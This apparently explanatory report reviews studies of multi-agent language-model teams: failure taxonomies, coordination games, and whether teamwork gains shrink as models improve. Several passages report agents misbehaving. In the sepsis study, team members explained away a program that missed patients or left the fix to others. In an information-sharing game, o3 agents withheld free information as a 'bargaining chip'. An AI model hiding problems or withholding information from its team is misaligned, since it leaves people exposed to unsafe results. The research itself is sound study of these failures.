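The Berkeley taxonomy comes from records of real agent teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (full records of a team's messages and actions) from seven open-source frameworks, which are ready-made scaffolds for agent teams. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents that play the chief executive, the programmer and the tester. Teams in other frameworks worked on math problems or operated simulated phone apps. Across the seven frameworks, teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks.

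Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each. They started without a list of failures and read until they found no new kinds. Then, in three rounds of five traces each, three annotators labeled the same traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the final rounds, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full collection. In a test against the experts, it reached a kappa of 0.77 and found 77% of the failures they had marked.

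The result is a list of fourteen failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes and their rates |
|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognizing that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), derailment (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignored input (1.9%), withheld information (0.85%) |
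| Checking the result | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The rates add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of the traces. Derailment would then make up 7.4% of failures, and the percentage of teams that derailed could be different.

In one case of withheld information, an agent operating a phone app knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor. The supervisor didn't ask, and the team repeatedly failed to log in. As with the broken gift-card shop, the cause of such a failure can be hard to identify, and the software may also have dropped the missing fact from the context. Mis-delegation has no category of its own, though some of it was probably counted under system design.

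Derailment, ignored input and withheld information make up only about a tenth of the failures. The most common ones, such as repeating steps or acting against one's own reasoning, can also happen to an agent working alone. Cemri and colleagues did not label the failures of single agents on the same tasks, so their figures don't show how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

### Testing the conjecture

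Cemri and colleagues nevertheless "conjecture that improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to deal with every failure in the taxonomy. They point out that organizations of sophisticated people can fail catastrophically if the organization has a flawed structure. Since they call this a conjecture, the question is how far their own data support it.

The researchers compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 100 programming tasks in MetaGPT, a framework that organizes its agents like an assembly line. Teams of GPT-4o had 39% fewer failures of system design than teams of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and substantially fewer failures between agents. Teams of both models often failed at checking their work. The two models aren't a real generation apart. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and the older model did better. Still, the comparison shows that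 changing the model can change how often failures occur between agents, which is hardly evidence for the conjecture.

A comparison of two frameworks is better evidence that failures come from dividing the work. When both used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in checking. This is roughly what one would expect, since ChatDev has separate phases for testing and review.

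Cemri and colleagues also redesigned ChatDev while keeping the model fixed. In the original version, an agent in a junior role sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Clarifying the roles and letting only the senior agent end a discussion raised the success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Another version, which sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, reached 40.6%. With so few tasks, these gains amount to three and five more completed tasks than the original. The same changes added less than two points on HumanEval, a standard programming test on which ChatDev already scored 89.6%.

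These results show that structure matters when the model stays the same, but a better model might also prevent the failures. For example, a new rule stopped the junior agent from ending the discussion, but a model that was better at keeping to its role might not have needed the rule.

The widest capability gap in the data is between two open-weight models, CodeLlama-7B from 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 2024. Cemri and colleagues ran each in both frameworks and labeled 100 traces per combination. The table shows how many traces had each failure, first for CodeLlama and then for Qwen.

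| Failure | In ChatDev | In MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Derailment | 76 → 9 | 57 → 0 |
| Ignored input | 42 → 2 | 40 → 12 |
| Not asking for clarification | 16 → 1 | 15 → 4 |
| Repeating steps | 97 → 96 | 99 → 35 |
| Not recognizing the end | 97 → 94 | 76 → 3 |
| Stopping too early | 25 → 1 | 26 → 47 |

The failures closest to coordination fell steeply in both frameworks, which counts against the conjecture. Some of that drop must come from greater general competence, since CodeLlama is a very weak model that would have trouble writing these programs alone. Repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop hardly changed in ChatDev but became much rarer in MetaGPT, so something in ChatDev's workflow seems to cause them whichever model it uses. The conjecture may hold for failures built into a framework, but it looks doubtful for derailment and ignored input.

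All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and today's models can do far more on their own. Measurements of individual failure modes in newer models are therefore a better guide to what has changed since.

### When safety is nobody's job

More recently, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents holds to the safety standards that each agent would apply alone. The study used five Claude models, up to the preview version of Claude Mythos.

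In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% while discharging everyone else costs an average of $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

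Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent split it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight programmer agents. Agents in this basic team shared files but could not message each other. In a second task with the same structure, agents built a program to recommend fifty news articles. One goal was to keep out misinformation and another was to attract views, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

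The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the basic team scored than a single agent.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

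Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest safety gap between teams and a single agent on the news task, but the largest on the other task. Testing it only on news would have suggested that its teams were nearly as safe as a single agent.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did each of these less often than single agents did. Some team members who saw the problem explained it away, said that someone else should fix it, or finished their module without mentioning it. Developers often want agents to stay within their assignments, and an agent that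 freely rewrote others' work could also do harm. But when eight agents are each responsible for one module, there may be no agent checking whether the whole program is safe.

Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the basic team on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors account for 84% of it. On the news task they account for only 16% of the gap, and that estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. The experiment randomly assigned teams but not behaviors, so these percentages don't prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The model that labeled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

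Srinivasan and colleagues tried several obvious remedies, but none reliably closed the gap. They had agents review each other's modules in three different arrangements, then repeated this with reviewers told to look for safety problems in the whole system. They told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the system's safety. They also tried having programmers report all concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat on sepsis with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

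Teams did best when one programmer was the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On sepsis, this combination brought teams of every model into the range of single agents. On news, teams came within a few points of single agents with every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The safety lead alone helped on sepsis with most models but did little on news. The written requirements alone gave a modest and uneven improvement. Agents did not test more when they had them, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the requirements made each programmer more cautious within their own module.

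Teams of eleven or twelve agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent. There were also some gaps for Opus 4.7 and smaller ones for the other models. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the Opus 4.1 teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

This is better evidence than the Berkeley data that dividing work can cause failures in capable models. The single agents came from the same models and did much better on safety, so lack of ability can't explain the sepsis gap. Yet the repaired teams still divided the work among the same nine agents. They needed one member to be responsible for the whole system. The basic team was also unusually badly arranged, since its members couldn't warn each other. And because the two goals conflicted, a lower safety score normally meant a cheaper program or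 more views. The teams struck a different balance from the single agents, which is serious when patients die as a result, but it doesn't mean the teams were unable to do the task.

Agents that work for different people are not a team by Marschak's definition, because their interests are not all shared. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of such agents with one coordinator serving everybody, in four settings where users share something scarce. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, groups of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. As the groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% to 25%. Here too, the right instructions could make up the loss. In a clinic where patients' agents competed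 for appointments, the success rate of Opus 5 groups rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's 84.3%, when every agent was told to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call.

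## The case that cooperation is separate from capability

Suppose the page agent in the gift-card shop asks whether balances are in dollars or cents, and the server agent replies that it would first like to see the layout of the checkout page. The server agent understood the question and could have answered in one word without any new skill. Nothing about how the work was divided prevented it from answering.

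A third view is that how well models work together depends on dispositions and conventions they pick up in training. A disposition is a tendency, such as answering a teammate's request before pursuing one's own. A convention is a shared way of reading a signal, such as taking 2500 to mean $25. If this view is right, general capability predicts neither, so a new model may be a better or worse teammate than its predecessor. Teamwork should then vary a lot between developers, improving in some model families and getting worse in others.

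### A game in which helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model play the employees of a company for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data, and each agent starts with its own share of them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. An agent that holds all four can submit the task to earn $10,000 and then receives a new one.

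A public directory shows which agent holds each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can make any number of requests and send any amount of information for free, and it keeps a copy of whatever it sends. The prompt instructs every agent to cooperate and to maximize the whole system's revenue. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so even a selfish agent has no reason to refuse.

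The best strategy is to ask every holder for the missing pieces, answer every request, and submit each task as soon as possible. Each task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Over 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each can therefore complete about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204, slightly more because the pieces spread among the agents as the game goes on. Yadav and colleagues treat 204 as the ceiling. They ran eight models five times each, and the table gives the results as percentages of that ceiling. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which software handled one side of the exchange.

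| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

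Yadav and colleagues measured general capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The correlation between these ratings and scores in the normal game was only 0.16. The most striking case is OpenAI's o3, which completed 34 tasks on average, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103.

### Unable or unwilling

A team can score badly because its agents don't ask for what they need, don't answer each other, or don't submit finished tasks. Automating one side at a time helps separate these causes.

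When replies are automatic, the software truthfully answers every request, and the agents only decide what to ask for and when to submit. Teams of o3 reached 94.9% in this setting, so they knew what to request and how to finish a task. When requests are automatic, the software asks for every missing piece in every round, and the agents decide whether to answer. Teams of o3 then reached only 15.2%, about the same as in the normal game, which suggests that o3 was able to play the game but withheld pieces its teammates requested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, answered readily but was poor at asking.

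The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's thoughts and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". A GPT-5-mini agent proposed swapping one figure for another, although both agents could have had both figures without a trade.

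However, these results don't fully separate cooperation from capability. With requests automated, o3-mini's score fell from 50.4% to 17.2%. Unwillingness is a poor explanation, because o3-mini had answered about 95% of requests in the normal game and almost never wrote about bargaining. Perhaps the constant automatic requests overwhelmed it. In the same condition, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it held all four pieces, so withholding can't explain all of its shortfall either.

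Some of the apparent unwillingness may also be a misunderstanding. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although senders lose nothing. In the example prompt that Yadav and colleagues published, agents are told to "transfer" information but not that they keep a copy. An attentive agent could notice that its list of holdings never shrinks, and an optimist would expect better models to do so. The prompt also displays each agent's revenue, which might suggest a contest. But hiding the revenues, the system notices and the agents' earlier thoughts together raised o3's output by only 22%, which is within the variation between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%.

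Two small changes had larger effects. One was to spell out the best strategy in three rules: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The other was to pay the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece shared. The table shows the average number of completed tasks.

| Model | Normal game | With rules | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 |
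| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that rules help models that lack competence, while bonuses help models that lack cooperation. This fits o3 but not GPT-5-mini, which had seemed unwilling to cooperate but gained more from the rules. One of the rules is to answer requests, so the rules address willingness too. The best evidence that o3 had been holding back is that its output nearly tripled with the bonus, which gave it no new information about how to complete a task. Even then, o3 reached only half of the ceiling.

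### Eight models, four of them from one laboratory

With so few models, a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. More capable models might generally cooperate better or worse, and this experiment could easily have missed either trend. In the split puzzles, Sun and colleagues did find smaller losses among more capable models.

The sample also leans toward OpenAI, which made four of the eight models, including the only three that scored below 20% when requests were automatic (o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini). Google's two models fit the optimistic view, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bargaining may therefore be specific to how OpenAI trained its models at the time.

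If the problem comes from a quirk of one laboratory's training, that would still support the third view, that training determines such habits. It would not support the suggestion in the paper's title that greater capability makes models less cooperative, and the laboratory could probably fix the problem. All eight models date from 2025. There appears to be no published rerun of the game with 2026 models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's newer models still haggle over free information.

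In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games from economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, as one would expect if cooperation depended on each developer's training.

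Capability did make some difference within model families. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its small ones about 40%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano. The estimates for the strongest models are rough, because each played only one trial against each fixed strategy.

A more basic problem is that players in a prisoner's dilemma can gain by defecting, whereas members of a team in Marschak's sense have nothing to gain at each other's expense. Affonso's coordination games, in which players mostly benefit from matching each other's choices, are closer to teamwork. All 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85 in these games, with no systematic difference between developers. Affonso's results therefore support the third view much better for willingness to cooperate with a rival than for coordination between partners.

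Newer models have dispositions of this kind too. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose how to divide credits between itself and another agent. When the prompt described the other agent as the model's own continuation, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved as if maximizing their combined credits. Its choices seemed to reflect concern for the other agent's results rather than a prediction of what a copy of itself would do.

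### A habit that training can change

More direct evidence that training shapes such habits comes from a number game in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026). Each player in a group of 2 to 17 chose a number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players could not talk. After each round they all received the same feedback, for example that the total was too low by 30.

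If the total is 30 too low and three players each add 30, it becomes 60 too high. Groups of people tended to correct by less than the full error, and some members helped by leaving their numbers unchanged. In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game, which no model did. Groups of models typically corrected by more than the full error and kept swinging above and below the target. Learning the exact size of the error helped people much more than it helped models, and some groups of models did worse when they had this information.

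These models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are older, and newer ones may behave differently. But Maini and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, with rewards for keeping its number and for giving a coherent reason based on the group's needs. After at most 200 training steps, it changed its number less often. Keeping a number requires no new skill, so this is a fairly clear case of a habit that matters to a group and that developers can train directly.

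### Coordinating with a stranger

Agents that are trying to help each other can also fail if they read the same signal differently. Zero-shot coordination means working well with an independently developed partner without first practicing together or agreeing on signals. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested it with nine small games, each built around one difficulty.

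In a game called Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, on the other side of a wall, has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without affecting the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and take 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can decline to guess and take half a point.

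If both players know that a lit bulb means "cat", they earn 10. But the opposite code would work equally well, and strangers don't know which one the other has in mind. Suppose Alice signals, and Bob understands her correctly with probability p. On average the pair then earns

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall lets Bob see the animal and guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Signaling is better only if p is above 75%, but between strangers with no shared code, p is 50%. People often solve such problems by choosing a focal point, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an option that stands out for reasons other than its payoff. Neither code stands out here, so Alice should remove the wall.

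Many models treated one code as more natural than the other. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro recognized that the choice was arbitrary but still decided that a lit bulb would usually mean "cat". As Bob, GPT-5.2 concluded that the natural meaning was "dog". When the models wrote programs to play the game, many relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog". But some programs put "on" first and others put "off" first, treating it as 0, so their codes could conflict. The method would also fail between agents working in different languages, since in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

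Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best policy. As Alice, they almost always removed the wall, and as Bob, they declined to guess from the light alone. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, roughly seventy times the size of Qwen3-14B, turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

Newer models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. The table shows how often three later models removed it at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model generates before answering.

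| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More thinking helped Claude Opus 5 a great deal and Grok 4.5 somewhat, but GPT-5.6 Sol remained far behind its predecessor at every setting. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 points at low effort to 0.9 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to imagine a shared code. Unlike OpenAI's, Google's newer model improved on its predecessor. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the light, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all twenty of its games as Alice, which means it removed the wall every time.

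These results apply less directly to agent teams, whose members are often copies of one model. Copies might share a code without agreeing on it first, and Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate successfully with itself this way. The low figures for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show that two copies of it would fail. But copies don't always share a code. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both cats and dogs.

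A written rule helped here too. Hayler and colleagues told the models to avoid any signal that they could replace with an equivalent one, and all pairings of four models then scored 5 points. The rule was too cautious for a ten-round version of the game, in which partners had time to establish a code. GPT-5.2 earned 83 points in that version without the rule and 50 with it, because under the rule it gave up points for certainty in every round.

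### Newer models with time to rehearse

The strongest evidence against the third view comes from some of the same researchers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, test it by pairing it with itself, and revise it. The finished program then played without the model's help, alongside programs developed in separate runs.

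In one of the games, two cooks prepare meals together in a kitchen. In one kitchen layout, programs from an older training method scored 172 with their usual partner and 36 with a partner from another run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196 in the same pairings. In a card game called Yokai, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 and 6.5 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 5.7 for a small sample of human pairs. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. The two most capable models generally made the best combination, and weaker models did worse.

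Some of this success could come from knowledge of the games from training. But GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchen layouts, and the models also did well in two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that capability has no bearing on cooperation. It fits better with the weaker claim that capability helps only when something directs it toward the partner. Chirra and colleagues also asked models to write programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves. More capable models scored higher with the copy, but the gap between that score and their score with strangers was larger. They were better both at inventing private codes and at avoiding them.

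The instruction alone doesn't explain the success, because Hayler and colleagues had also told their agents to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners. Repeated testing seems to have been essential. GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually gambled on the light in Cat & Dog, wrote programs that worked well with unfamiliar partners in the kitchen game once it could test and revise them. The games also differ, so testing may not be the only reason. An agent in a working team usually can't rehearse a conversation with its teammates, although a developer could build rehearsal into the scaffold.

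### From games to delegated work

Yadav and colleagues argue that their game makes cooperation unusually easy, so real teams probably have more trouble. When teams grew from ten agents to twenty, DeepSeek-R1 dropped from over 40% of the ceiling to about 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro declined only slightly, to 73%. But the game also leaves out some of the help that real teams get, such as a developer who finds agents haggling and can quickly add the three rules to their prompts.

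A model's behavior in one setting may not carry over to another. *MECoBench* (2026) tested models alone and in pairs on tasks in simulated physical environments. Models that did better alone also tended to do better in pairs, and GPT-5-mini, which had earlier seemed unwilling to share information, was one of the two best models overall. However, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that the performance of open-weight models did not rise steadily with size. But size is only a rough measure of capability, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than most of the language models in that test.

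Programming is closer to the work that people delegate. In *Agensh* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol found and claimed their own parts of a job without an orchestrator. On five difficult programming tasks with a six-hour limit, a single agent's programs passed 19.3% of the tests on average, and those of a team of 128 passed 28.8%. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol were able to build on each other's work, despite the model's gamble on the light in Cat & Dog. But 128 agents can do far more work in six hours than one, so much of the team's effort could have been wasted even with a gain of about half. A test such as CooperBench, in which two coding agents share one codebase, is better suited to measuring that waste.

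## How to tell whether coordination failures have shrunk

The 128 agents in *Agensh* beat a single agent, but that doesn't show how well they coordinated. Suppose one agent, given a week, could have passed twice as many tests as the team. The team would then have fallen far short of what its members could do, even though it was still the better choice for a six-hour deadline. Any conclusion about whether coordination has improved from one model to the next therefore depends on which numbers people compare.

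### Three quantities that move separately

- The team's score is the share of the work that the team gets right.
- The coordination gap, as before, is the solo score with all the information minus the team's score.
- The gain is the team's score minus the score of a single agent under the same limits, such as the same deadline or the same budget.

Suppose a company gives the same programming job to four models. The figures are invented, and the scores are percentages of tests passed.

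| Model | One agent, six hours | One agent, no deadline | Team, six hours | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 | +20 |
| Better all round | 50 | 90 | 70 | 20 | +20 |
| Better on long jobs | 30 | 90 | 50 | 40 | +20 |
| Faster alone | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Each of the other models differs from the original in only one of the three quantities. The model that is better all round raises the team's score by 20 points, but its teams waste as much of its ability as before. The model that is better on long jobs doubles the gap, although its teams do exactly what the old teams did. With the model that is faster when working alone, the company no longer has a reason to use a team, but the teams are no worse than before.

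Many experiments run only one single-agent condition and use it for both comparisons. The gain is then the gap with its sign reversed, and readers can easily mistake a statement about one for a statement about the other.

### Points, shares and odds

Whether the gap between solo and team scores has shrunk can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a share of the solo score. Suppose model A scores 40% alone and 20% in a team, and a newer model B scores 90% alone and 70% in a team. The gap is 20 percentage points for both models, but that is half of A's solo score and about 22% of B's.

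| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 20 | 20 |
| Share of the solo score lost | 50% | 22% |
| Odds of success in a team, divided by odds alone | 0.375 | 0.26 |
| Failures in a team, divided by failures alone | 1.3 | 3 |

The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Model A's odds fall from 40/60 (0.667) to 20/80 (0.25), a ratio of 0.375. Model B's fall from 90/10 (9) to 70/30 (2.33), a ratio of 0.26. So between A and B, coordination has stayed the same, improved or deteriorated, depending on which row is used to compare them.

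All of these measures are valid. If coordination failures affect jobs at random and ruin a fraction f of those that would otherwise have succeeded, the team's score is the solo score times (1 − f), and the share lost estimates f directly. On that assumption, B's teams coordinate much better than A's. But someone who runs a hospital system on model B would care more that using a team instead of one agent triples the number of failures.

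The choice matters for real results too. GPT-5's loss of only 6% in *The Collaboration Tax* corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.08. A weak model that fell from 0.575 to half of that would have an odds ratio of 0.30, and so would look better than GPT-5. (Those puzzles give partial credit, so treating the scores as chances of success is only approximate.)

### Better handovers, longer jobs

Longer jobs can cancel out even a large improvement in the models. If one bad handover ruins the result, a team that gets 99% of handovers right completes a job with 50 of them about 61% of the time (0.99^50). A team using a newer model might make a tenth as many mistakes and get 99.9% right, but it would also complete a job with 500 handovers about 61% of the time (0.999^500).

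If a team's jobs get harder, the share it completes may stay the same even when mistakes in the agents' messages become ten times rarer. The completion rate matters for deciding whether to trust the team with the job, while the mistake rate is the better measure of whether the models have become better teammates. A benchmark that adds harder tasks with every edition can also hide this improvement, unless it keeps some of the old tasks.

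### A threshold near 45 percent

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems? Why Not Both?* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that teams help less as the underlying models improve, and that the strongest models often do better alone, according to the summary in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, which they published in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

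They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, usually with three workers:

- In an independent team, the agents work apart and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A centralized team works through an orchestrator, which also checks the agents' results.
- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers exchange some messages directly.

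The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, in all five structures on four benchmarks. It tested only eight on two more benchmarks because Anthropic had retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then. The resulting 260 configurations (4 × 9 × 5 + 2 × 8 × 5) all used the same tools and task prompts. The table shows average scores.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team |
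|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

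Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average gain over a single agent was about zero, but individual gains ranged from +81% of the single agent's score (centralized teams on Finance Agent) to −70% (independent teams on PlanCraft).

The records of the teams' work suggest why. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could see the inventory. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and discussing them used up the budget.

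To find a general rule, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of communication. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Below that threshold, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm. Kim and colleagues call this capability saturation.

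The journal version reports that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, or fifteen of sixteen (eight models on two benchmarks). The scores for individual models give the same count if teamwork is measured by the best of the four kinds of team in each case. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the best of four team scores will often beat the single agent's score by luck. If the average of the four team scores is used instead, the threshold is right in thirteen cases. The three misses are all on Terminal-Bench, where the threshold predicted that teams would do better than a weak single agent and they didn't.

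### What survives the checks

The 260 configurations were tested on only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark share its peculiarities, so they are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis to account for this grouping. Separately, they corrected for testing nineteen effects at once, since some would look real by chance. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing a pattern this strong if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers look for values below 0.05.

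| Effect | Original | Allowing for grouping | Correcting for many tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores are higher where the single agent's score is higher | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Extra agents help less where the single agent's score is higher | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Coordination costs more on tasks with many tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| More capable models score higher | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.056 |

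Only the effect in the first row passes both checks. It shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for a team too, which is much less surprising than the capability saturation Kim and colleagues say it confirms. The threshold comes from the effect in the second row, which passes neither check, and from the 0.040, which is also indistinguishable from zero. So even if the threshold is real, its location is uncertain.

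The journal version describes the threshold more cautiously than its title suggests, as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The equation picked the best structure for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, which were similar to those used in it. It did worse on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It recommended a hybrid team for all three, which wasn't the best choice for any of them.

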